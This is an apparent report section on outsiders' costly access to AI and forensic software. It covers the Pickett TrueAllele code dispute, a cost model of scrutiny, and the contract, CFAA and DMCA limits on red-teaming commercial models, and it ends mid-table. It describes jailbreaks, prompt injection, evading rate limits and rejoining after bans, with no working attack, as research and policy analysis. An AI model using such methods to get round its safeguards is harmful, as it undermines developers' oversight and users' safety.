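# AI transparency that exists on paper but is costly to use

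## What does it mean for transparency to exist but cost too much to use?

AI transparency is the extent to which people outside a company or public agency can find out how its AI systems work and behave. Some of it comes from documents that developers publish voluntarily, and the rest depends on outsiders getting access. Companies sell access to their models to almost anyone, some invite researchers to apply for free or deeper access, and freedom of information laws let citizens ask public bodies for records about the software they run. These routes make external scrutiny possible, meaning testing, research, reporting or auditing by people who do not work for the developer or agency they examine.

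Access to information can be formally available but go unused because there is too much friction. Formal availability means that a rule, product or promise permits access, however hard it is to use. Friction means any expense, time commitment or legal risk that an outsider must take on to use a disclosure formally open to them. A murder prosecution in New Jersey illustrates the problem in unusual detail, because both sides wrote down the terms they would accept and a court then examined them.

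### The offer in State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered two guns and a ski mask. Some of the DNA on them was too scant or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the prosecution sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better a mixed sample fits one person's DNA than a stranger's. The program linked the defendant Corey Pickett to one gun and the mask. TrueAllele is a statistical program unrelated to today's chatbots, but Pickett's lawyers were in the same position as anyone who must answer the output of a privately owned system. They asked for TrueAllele's source code, the human-readable instructions that make it run, to check that the program did the mathematics the company had described.

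In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, described the terms on which Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert read its code. The company would choose the time and place, and its representative would watch while a camera recorded. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to give them to the company afterwards. The expert could not bring in a phone or run the code. Any breach of the confidentiality agreement carried an automatic fine of $1,000,000.

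The company later dropped several conditions, including the surrender of notes and what a prosecutor's letter called significant inspection fees. The prosecution also offered its own office as the venue, which saved the defence a trip. But the $1 million liability stayed, and it covered negligent mishandling as well as deliberate leaks. The defence would also have had to accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania courts over that liability and buy insurance with $3 million of liability cover. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer retained by the defence, did not believe any expert would agree to such terms.

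TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert, estimated that a careful reader covers ten lines an hour, so reading it all would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. He gave the estimate in a declaration arguing that the defence did not need the code at all. The judges used it against his side, reasoning that if understanding the code takes eight years, supervised reading with a pen is not an adequate offer. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit, because reviewers seldom read a program from the first line to the last. They run it, search it and go to the parts that look wrong. The offer ruled out running the program, so the defence would have had to work more like Perlin's slow reader than a reviewer would choose to.

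The trial judge had seen no such problem. He denied the defence's request in June 2020, observing that the prosecution was willing to let an expert come in, view the code and take notes. By then the parties had put off argument at least seven times while they tried to agree on terms. The Appellate Division reversed him in February 2021. It directed him to compel disclosure of the source code and related development records under "an appropriate protective order" to keep the material confidential, and then to finish the hearing on whether the software was reliable enough for a jury to hear about. It left the details of the order to him, but noted that the Northern District of California has a model order for patent cases, which often involve enormous commercial stakes, and that this order has no financial penalty clause and lets reviewers print portions of code.

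The appeals court did not find TrueAllele unreliable. By its own count, eighteen courts had taken a different view from its own and denied requests for independent evaluation of the code. Within two weeks, the county prosecutor asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), the prosecutor argued that the opinion "relied on incorrect information".

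### Friction and refusal

A refusal of access is easy to see and appeal. When access is offered on burdensome terms, the party offering it can point to the offer, as the trial judge in Pickett also did. The argument then moves from whether outsiders may look to whether they are being unreasonable about the terms. New Jersey's attorney general argued on appeal that the prosecution was willing to disclose and that the defence was unreasonably dissatisfied.

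The line between refusing access and offering it on burdensome terms is not always sharp. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), another TrueAllele case, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the government reported that Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose its code, but attached a proposed protective order with terms for disclosing it. Disputes over access can continue after a court orders it. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) described defence teams in two cases who learned that they would get only a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. After pressing further, they obtained an electronic copy that they could run and test. The Ellis order also covered the outside code libraries that the program depends on, according to Matthews's (2022) guide for defence lawyers. Without those libraries,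 the source code may not run.

Some judges think the defence doesn't need to see the code. Judge Emil Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote for a federal appeals court that TrueAllele evidence was admissible although the defendant had not seen the code. He relied on the difference between black-box access, which means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which means seeing its internal workings too. This difference matters equally for AI models. Anderson's lawyers had good black-box access, with a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it, a description of the algorithm and a log of changes to the code. They could have tested the program on mixtures of known composition and counted its mistakes. Perlin made the same case more bluntly in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence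 is Reliable*, asking why anyone would spend ten years reading code when they could test the software on data.

Anderson concerned whether a method is testable enough for a jury to hear about it, while Pickett concerned what a defendant may examine before a judge decides that. Although the legal questions differ, the rulings reflect an underlying disagreement about whether cheap black-box access makes up for white-box access that few can afford.

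Evidence from DNA software supports each side in part. In 2016 a federal judge ordered access to the code of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, and reviewers found an undisclosed function that dropped data from the calculation and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The function appears to have been added after a validation study, and validating one version of a program does not show that a later version is reliable. STRmix, a rival program, is a weaker example. The Pickett opinion also cites errors in STRmix as a success for code review, but the judges conceded that testing had caught them first. The vendor, STRmix (2021), also published a correction of several statements in the briefs the judges drew on.

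Black-box comparison also has limits. Cybergenetics ran five other programs on the Anderson data, and Bove described their results as similar to TrueAllele's figure of 11.5 trillion to one. But the figures in the table Forensic Magazine printed range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five implicated Anderson, but the highest is about ten billion times the lowest, and a juror might weigh those two figures quite differently.

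Anderson shows how the terms of access can keep restricting an expert after the access ends. The defence hired an expert who had already reviewed TrueAllele's code in Ellis, for a week by Perlin's account. He named no specific fault at the Anderson hearing, and Bove counted that against the defence. But he was still under the Ellis protective order, and Anderson's lawyers had not asked for relief from it. They would have needed to file another motion before another judge to use anything he had seen in Ellis.

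### Money, time and legal risk in AI systems

Outsiders who want to examine commercial AI models also face expense, delay and legal risk. Researchers reach most of these models through an API, a paid interface that lets software send queries to a company's model and receive answers. Companies generally charge by the amount of text, so more thorough tests cost more. Rate limits, which cap how many queries or how much text an account may send in a given time, make large tests slow. The legal risk comes mainly from the terms of service, the contract users accept, which forbids certain uses of the model. Someone who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may break that contract, and can then lose their account or face a legal claim.

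Companies make access cheaper or easier for some outsiders. A researcher access programme gives chosen applicants free credits, higher limits or deeper access. An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that a developer selects to test its models or inspect its practices. In both cases, the company decides who benefits. Safe harbors would apply more generally. A legal safe harbor is a binding promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts.

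People seeking information about government systems usually file a public records request, which asks a public body for its documents under a freedom of information law. The main obstacles are fees and delays. Legal risk matters less, at least until the public body refuses and the requester must either give up or sue.

### Three older names for the problem

Scholars of public administration studied this problem well before companies sold access to language models. In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan examined why people often don't receive public benefits they qualify for or don't vote when they have the right to. They described three kinds of costs that get in the way. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, fees, documents and appointments. Psychological costs are the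 stress, stigma and loss of control that come with the process.

All three fit Pickett's case. His lawyers needed an engineer who had already examined two rival programs just to specify what to ask for. Complying meant months of negotiation and an insurance policy. Reading under a camera, when a careless moment could cost a million dollars, would presumably have been unpleasant enough to affect the work.

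The economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "sludge" for friction that makes it harder for people to do what is in their own interest, such as a subscription that takes a click to start and a phone call to end. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in his 2021 book *Sludge* and urged institutions to audit themselves for it. Sunstein accepts that some paperwork is justified because it stops fraud or protects privacy, but "sludge" is still a term of complaint, whereas "friction" leaves open whether there is a good reason for an obstacle, as there may have been in Pickett. The judges who ordered disclosure in that case also found that the code was a trade secret, and the defence's own draft order would have barred experts with an interest in competing software from seeing it.

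The third name comes from American law, which uses it to defend keeping information hard to gather. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for its criminal-history summaries, or rap sheets, on the Medico brothers. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died and withheld the file of the surviving brother, Charles. Much of what a rap sheet contains was already public. A reporter could have collected the arrest information at local courthouses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

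In 1989 the Supreme Court sided with the FBI in a decision that brought the idea of "practical obscurity" into freedom of information law. As Schulz explains in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, details in court records can be so hard to find that a person has a privacy interest in keeping anyone from publishing them in one collection. The justices thus accepted that the difficulty of reaching a record affects how public it is. They valued the obscurity because it protected a private individual, so the decision gives little direct support to a company or agency whose own conduct is hard to examine.

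### When an outsider goes ahead

A simple rule captures how these costs act together. An outsider goes ahead only if

p × V > F + (h × w) + (q × L)

where p is the chance of a useful finding and V is what that finding is worth to the outsider. On the other side, F stands for fees, h for hours of work, w for the value of an hour, q for the chance of legal action and L for what that action would cost. Nobody fills in such a formula before starting a study. People do weigh these things roughly, and the rule shows which of them matter most.

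In an example with invented numbers, a funded institute and a doctoral student, both outsiders, want to run the same test on a commercial model. Each has a one-in-four chance of a finding worth $100,000 to them and a 2% chance of facing legal action. The institute has a lawyer and insurance, so a dispute would cost it $100,000. The student has neither, so a dispute would cost them $1 million, counting legal bills, possible damages and a derailed career.

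| | Funded institute | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the test (25% × $100,000) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Fees | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Time (200 hours at $60 or $30) | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Legal risk (2% × $100,000 or $1 million) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Decision | Goes ahead | Stays out |

Excluding legal risk, the test costs the student $10,000 and the institute $16,000. When legal risk is included, only the institute runs the test. Halving the chance of legal action would cut the student's total cost to $20,000, which is low enough for the student to run the test, but free credits would only bring it down to $26,000, which is still too high.

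Higher fees have a different effect. If they rise from $4,000 to $12,000, the institute's total cost reaches $26,000, so it stops too and nobody runs the test. Friction therefore changes both how much scrutiny there is and who does it. The second effect is easy to overlook because some testing continues. It matters if institutes and students look for different things, or if the institute hopes to stay on good terms with the company it is testing.

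Restrictions on an inspection can also shrink the left-hand side of the rule, which a list of costs would miss. Adams objected that he could not run TrueAllele's code, use the internet or email colleagues in biology and statistics during an inspection. Each ban lowers p, the chance of finding anything, without lowering the cost of looking. V includes only what the finding is worth to the person who looks. A flaw in a widely used model may matter to millions of people who bear none of the cost of discovering it, so a test can be well worth doing for society and still fail the rule for everyone able to do it.

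### Why a small chance of a huge loss weighs so much

Because a fee has a known size, a researcher can include it in a grant application or run fewer queries to reduce it. The possible loss from a lawsuit has no known limit, and running a smaller study does not reduce it proportionally. The rule multiplies a loss by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts as much as a certain fee of $10,000, and a large enough loss at the same 1% chance would outweigh any fee.

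That arithmetic understates the problem for anyone without reserves because it gives a lost dollar the same weight for everyone. Economists often assume instead that the harm depends on the share of a person's wealth that is lost. Suppose a student has $50,000 and faces a 2% chance of losing $45,000 of it. The average loss is $900. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, the standard version of that assumption, the student would pay about $2,250 to avoid the risk, two and a half times the average loss. An institute with $20 million would pay barely more than $900 to avoid the same risk. Bankruptcy law reduces this difference by limiting how much money a person with few assets can lose, but it does not restore a lost degree or reputation.

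The risk grows with repetition. An expert who accepts a 2% chance of being caught on each of ten jobs has about an 18% chance of being caught at least once. The outsider seldom knows the true percentage, and few people dismiss a threat when they can't tell whether it is serious.

The insurance demand in Pickett would have turned this kind of risk back into something like a fee. That would have helped only a defendant who could find a willing insurer and pay the premium, and Pickett was represented by the public defender.

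## What does a researcher risk by testing a commercial AI model without permission?

A researcher is most likely to lose their account. AI companies can suspend anyone they suspect of breaking their rules, and several have suspended people doing legitimate research. A lawsuit would cost far more, but no AI company is publicly known to have sued an independent researcher for testing its model. Researchers still can't rule out a lawsuit, because the companies' contracts forbid much ordinary safety research and Congress passed the relevant American computer laws in 1986 and 1998, long before commercial language models existed.

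### What the contracts forbid

Safety researchers often use red teaming, which means attacking a system to see how it fails. The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals' ChatGPT accounts, forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". They also forbid reverse engineering the models, extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits and using output to develop competing models. These clauses have obvious commercial and protective purposes, but they apply to researchers too. Any jailbreak study bypasses a safety mitigation, and a script that sends ChatGPT 5,000 questions extracts output automatically.

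The ban on automation matters less to anyone who pays for the API, which is designed for automated queries. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also ban bots and scripts unless they use an API key. Researchers may therefore automate tests of a model but not of the chatbot that most people use, and the two can behave differently because companies add their own instructions and filters to the chatbot. A researcher testing how ChatGPT handles questions about self-harm over thousands of conversations would have to type the questions by hand or break the contract.

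The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for API and business customers also restricts reverse engineering, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" and any other attempt to discover the underlying components of its systems. That wording could cover a study that infers a model's size from its answers. OpenAI exempts models that sort or classify data from its ban on competing models, but only if the customer doesn't distribute them. A university group that trained a detector of dangerous answers on OpenAI's output would lose the exemption if it published the detector, and would then have to argue that the detector doesn't compete with anything OpenAI sells.

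Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers both API customers and people using the Claude chatbot, is stricter on training and more explicit on jailbreaks. Users need prior authorization to train any AI model, competing or not, on Claude's output. They also need it for jailbreaking and for prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that the model reads. Anthropic's commercial contract separately bans reverse engineering and building a competing product, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry on a site that tracks such documents.

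Anthropic's consumer terms contain the vaguest clause, which forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause could cover publishing an accurate but embarrassing finding. No public case shows Anthropic using it that way, but a university lawyer advising a student has to go by the wording.

Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting except within the company's own safety and bug testing programmes. Its generative AI policy, revised that December, lets Google make exceptions at its discretion, on grounds that include science and education. xAI's business terms ban reverse engineering and using its services to develop anything similar or competitive. An acceptable use policy that xAI published in 2025 barred users from circumventing safeguards unless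 they belonged to an official red team or otherwise had the company's permission.

Meta's Llama models are a partial exception because researchers can download them and run them on their own computers, so Meta has no account to suspend. Researchers are still bound by contract, and Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, forbids users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so it would probably learn of a breach only when the researcher published.

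### Permission to look for flaws

Nearly all the exceptions for research depend on the company's consent. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or whose owner has authorized the work. Because Anthropic owns Claude, an outsider who wants to jailbreak it still needs Anthropic's permission.

Many companies also run bug bounties, schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These began with conventional security problems, such as a fault that lets an intruder read other people's accounts. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's security programme on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties, also excludes jailbreaks and asks people to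 email them to a separate address. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester is acting in good faith, but it will generally presume good faith if the tester follows the rules.

The companies do want some of these results. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form lets anyone submit a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests, if it draws out information about biological threats. It is unclear whether inviting people to report a jailbreak counts as the "prior authorization" they need to look for one. A researcher could reasonably argue that it does, but would have to do so after the company had objected.

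### Losing the account

Enforcement usually starts with automated monitoring, and the companies need little proof to act. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or terminate their access, though it says that triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI may close an account if it determines that the user broke its terms or that their use could cause risk or harm to the company or anyone else.

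API customers get somewhat better terms. OpenAI promises them reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension, and to restore access once they have fixed the problem. That helps a business whose app caused the problem, but a red-teaming researcher may have to end the study to fix it.

A ban can also apply to more than one account. Anthropic forbids a banned user to open a new account or use an existing one, and forbids others to give that person access. If a doctoral student were banned over a jailbreak experiment and used a labmate's account to finish an unrelated chapter, both of them would be breaking the rules.

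*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the main record of account suspensions. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney all suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. It leaves out most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts were suspended or whether each suspension was a mistake.

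The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of copyrighted film scenes. Midjourney suspended Southen's account repeatedly without warning or explanation. Each time, he lost his subscription without a refund, and his losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

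Midjourney then changed its terms to warn that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a deterrent to copyright research. A researcher who deliberately reproduces a film still to prove that the generator will do it comes close to what the clause describes, though the clause would also apply to an ordinary infringer.

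Users can now appeal suspensions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much harder to find out what happens to researchers' appeals. The answer would affect how seriously to take the risk. A wrongful suspension that the company reverses in two days is a nuisance, but one that lasts three months can stop a researcher from finishing a conference paper.

### What a company could claim for breach of contract

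If a company did more than suspend the researcher's account, its most obvious legal claim would be breach of contract. It would generally have to show that the breach caused a loss, which is difficult when the researcher paid for every query and damaged nothing.

OpenAI's API agreement limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a student who had spent $3,600 would normally owe at most $3,600. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or "willful misconduct", a phrase the agreement doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that a student who jailbreaks a model is breaking the contract on purpose, and that this is willful misconduct. The student would answer that the phrase must mean something worse than openly conducted research, since otherwise the limit would protect only careless customers. The limit also doesn't apply when a third party, such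 as a copyright owner, sues OpenAI over what the customer did and the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs.

Anthropic's consumer terms put more of the risk on the user. Anthropic limits its own liability to six months of the user's fees or $100, whichever is greater, while users must cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees from a breach or an "alleged breach", with no stated maximum. Some jurisdictions wouldn't enforce all of this, but the indemnity clause is the closest to the $1 million liability in Pickett.

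A researcher who hasn't violated anti-hacking law can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, a federal appeals court found that the data company hiQ Labs probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, hiQ lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. Because hiQ was selling what it copied, that sum is a poor guide to what an academic would face.

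### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and lets injured companies sue. For years, researchers feared that violating a website's terms of service might count as exceeding authorized access, which would make a breach of contract a federal crime.

The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites banned false information. John Bates, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms didn't by itself violate the act's access provision. He dismissed the case because the researchers therefore had no reason to fear prosecution under it. His ruling didn't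 bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The justices held that he hadn't exceeded authorized access, because the act covers people who obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to access. They described the test as whether the gates are up or down. In a footnote, they left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can count as gates.

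It is unclear how that test applies to a jailbreak. A company could call its safety training a gate that the researcher forced. The researcher could reply that a paying customer sent text through the company's own channel, and that the model generated an answer instead of opening a closed file. That reply seems stronger when the request is for something like an abusive joke, which involves no stored information to protect, than when the prompt extracts private data the model memorised during training. Longpre and colleagues also concluded that such attacks complicate the legal analysis, and no court appears to have settled the point.

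A private claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year. *Van Buren* tied loss to technological harm, such as corrupted files, so bad publicity shouldn't count toward that amount, though the cost of investigating an attack might.

Researchers face the most legal risk after a company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Power Ventures violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after it received a cease-and-desist letter and by working around Facebook's technical blocks. The court said that breaking the terms of use alone wouldn't have been enough. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban looks more like Power Ventures than like the researchers in *Sandvig*.

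Criminal prosecution is a remote risk. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged", and that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough for charges. But a later administration can change the policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Its protection for research covers only the search for security flaws, not tests of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

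### The Copyright Office's decision on red teaming

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which uses to exempt. Security research already has an exemption. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. Academic researchers supported the idea, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Office in favour of protecting AI research.

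The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, but the reason helped researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office thought an exemption unnecessary partly because common red-teaming methods don't, on their own, bypass a lock under section 1201. The office named jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. The center sided with the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification, so it had some reason to present the result as a success.

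"Partial win" is still a fair description. A researcher threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak can now cite the Copyright Office in reply. But a court could disagree with the Office, and an exemption would have made that much less likely. Anyone who has to break encryption to study bias rather than security probably still risks liability. Even a full exemption would not have affected claims under the contract or the CFAA, as the table shows.

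| What the researcher does | Contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses jailbreak prompts | OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it; Anthropic may authorize it | Unsettled; a weak claim against an ordinary paying user | Not a violation by itself, according to the Copyright Office |
| Gets around a rate limit | OpenAI forbids it | Unsettled | Not a violation by itself, according to the Copyright Office |
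| Opens a new account after a ban | Anthropic forbids it | A stronger claim, especially after a written order to stop | Not a violation by itself, according to the Copyright Office |
| Breaks encryption to reach the software | OpenAI and Anthropic forbid bypassing protective measures | A stronger claim | Probably a violation unless the purpose is security research |

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. Weiss filed in mid-2023 for a decision in October 2024, so on the same timetable, petitions for the 2027 round would have been due in the summer of 2026. A researcher starting a project now would have to wait at least most of a year for any new exemption.

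### The problem as researchers described it in 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues brought these contractual and legal worries together and argued that companies should promise to protect good-faith research. More than 350 people signed their open letter making the same request. In an announcement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that only a relatively small group, chosen by the companies, had legal authorization to test models that millions of people were already using.

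The paper compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the seven had clearly promised legal protection for research on every kind of model flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected security research, and OpenAI added academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported harmful output immediately. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in much detail how they enforced their rules, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

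The paper also includes colleagues' experiences. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a method, then copied what had gone unpunished. Others chose milder subjects, testing text when images would have been more revealing but also more likely to cause trouble. Some shared findings only with close contacts because they didn't know whether publishing would get them banned.

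These accounts are plausible, but they came from informal discussions, and the authors acknowledged that the sample was skewed. It left out people who had given up on such research or never started, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. It also drew on a circle of researchers who were campaigning for a remedy, which would tend to make the problem look larger. The paper can show that these reactions occur, but not how common they are.

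Some practices have changed since. Anthropic's consumer terms now direct users to an appeals process, and OpenAI has a safety bounty. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* offers companies ready-made wording for a promise not to take legal action. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2024 promise still stands. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, contains no such promise and refers readers to the bug bounty's own rules. The ban on bypassing safeguards, which was central to the complaint, is still in the contracts.

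### How much research does the risk prevent?

Few cases are known. Researchers have lost accounts at four or more companies, though how many is unknown. The closest thing to a lawsuit against a researcher is an argument OpenAI made when The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT into reproducing its articles. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that this research amounted to hacking. OpenAI was responding to a wealthy opponent that had sued first, but a researcher could still conclude that the company's lawyers are willing to describe adversarial prompting as hacking.

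The large published literature is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim that companies' terms deter research, which is that they stop most of it. Longpre and colleagues themselves cited dozens of studies that broke the safeguards of commercial models, and described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

The absence of lawsuits puts a rough upper limit on the chance of being sued. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose 1,000 research teams have jailbroken commercial models and none has been sued. The chance of a suit would then be at most about 0.3% per team. If the chance is 0.3% rather than 2%, the total cost to the doctoral student in the earlier example falls from $30,000 to $13,000, and the student should go ahead.

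The trials aren't really independent, though. A handful of companies decide whether to sue, and one policy change would alter the odds for everyone at once. The teams that went ahead may also have picked the safer projects. So the calculation is decent evidence about the risk of a typical jailbreak paper in a tolerant period, but poor evidence about the risk of the first study to lead a company to lose a large customer.

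The risk may affect which models researchers test more than whether they test any. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent red teaming in their field focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's downloadable Llama models. Researchers liked Llama partly because nobody could terminate their access for violating a usage policy. But OpenAI's models were popular, capable and easy to reach through an API, so fear of suspension explains only part of the pattern.

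Survey evidence on researchers' fear of legal action comes mostly from related fields. In a survey published in 2016 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The question concerned reporting a flaw after finding it, and a researcher afraid of legal action might instead publish the flaw without telling the company, or stay silent. In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people who studied X, formerly Twitter, and a majority feared that the company would sue them. There seems to be no comparable survey of people who test AI models, or of those who decided not to.

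### Evidence from social media

Researchers who study social media have faced more open hostility. In October 2020 Facebook ordered Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University to shut down a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. The researchers refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Facebook cited a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission publicly replied that the settlement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

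AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, ended a study of Instagram in July 2021, although it had not been sued. It had recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts the app favoured, and found signs that it promoted pictures of people showing more skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that year that the project broke its terms and, by AlgorithmWatch's account, threatened to escalate. Facebook denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch said it stopped because it couldn't risk a legal fight with a company of that size. This is a clear case of legal risk deterring research, but a count of lawsuits would not include it because none was filed.

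In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform, and demanded millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost. X relied partly on its terms of service, which forbid scraping (collecting data from a site automatically), and partly on the CFAA. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who fears having to pay for business a company loses because of a true report, but the center still had to defend itself for almost eight months.

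These disputes show that large technology companies sometimes use their terms against critics, and that a threat can end a project without a court hearing, but AI labs may not behave the same way. Platform researchers often collect other users' posts or data, so a company can object on privacy grounds. It wouldn't have that objection to someone prompting a model from their own account. AI labs also have more use for the results, since they can learn what to fix from a published jailbreak, and they sometimes pay for jailbreaks.

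But the labs' restraint may be less generous than it seems, because they can often stop a determined outsider by closing an account, while a social media platform may need a lawyer. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that testing a leading AI model usually requires an account and that other people's conversations with it aren't public, whereas outsiders can read many social media posts without the platform's help.

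## What do researchers get when they ask a company for access?

Most researchers who ask an AI company for help can hope for a modest amount of free API credit. A few organisations get far more, including access to unreleased models, internal documents and sometimes a desk in the company's offices, but they usually must accept limits on what they may examine and publish.

### Free credits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run researcher access programmes. Under the terms they published in 2025, OpenAI offered up to $1,000 in API credits, which expired after 12 months, and reviewed applications once a quarter. Anthropic offered credits to people working on AI safety and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and reviewed applications monthly. Google also reviewed applications monthly, but accepted only people at academic institutions and could grant or withdraw access at its discretion.

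A $1,000 grant is enough for a pilot study, but it would cover only a quarter of the fees in the earlier example of the doctoral student. That student would not have taken part even with all the fees paid. Free credits from Anthropic also don't necessarily include permission to jailbreak Claude.

OpenAI also reviews applications only quarterly, so researchers who apply the day after a review wait about three months for the next one. By then, the company may have replaced the model they wanted to study.

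The eligibility rules also affect which questions researchers can afford to ask. A journalist who wants to know how Gemini answers questions about an election wouldn't qualify for Google's academic programme, and an economist testing whether Claude rates job applicants fairly might struggle to present that as alignment research. There seem to be no public figures on how many applications the companies reject, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies favour friendly projects.

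Credits normally pay for models already on sale. OpenAI made an exception in December 2024, when it gave safety researchers three weeks to apply for early access to its o3 model and then chose among the applicants. Early access is valuable because the company can still fix or withhold the model if testers find a problem, but most of it goes to invited evaluators.

### What a company can give an invited evaluator

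An evaluator can have deep access to a model but no time to use it, or plenty of time but little idea of how the company trained it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and time separately. The paper covers tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

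Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Black-box access lets evaluators see the model's answers and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some control over them. Evaluators might fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) or see the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets them see and alter the model's internal calculations.

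The information includes the contents of the training data, how the company has set up the product, the results of its own tests and the safeguards it uses. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
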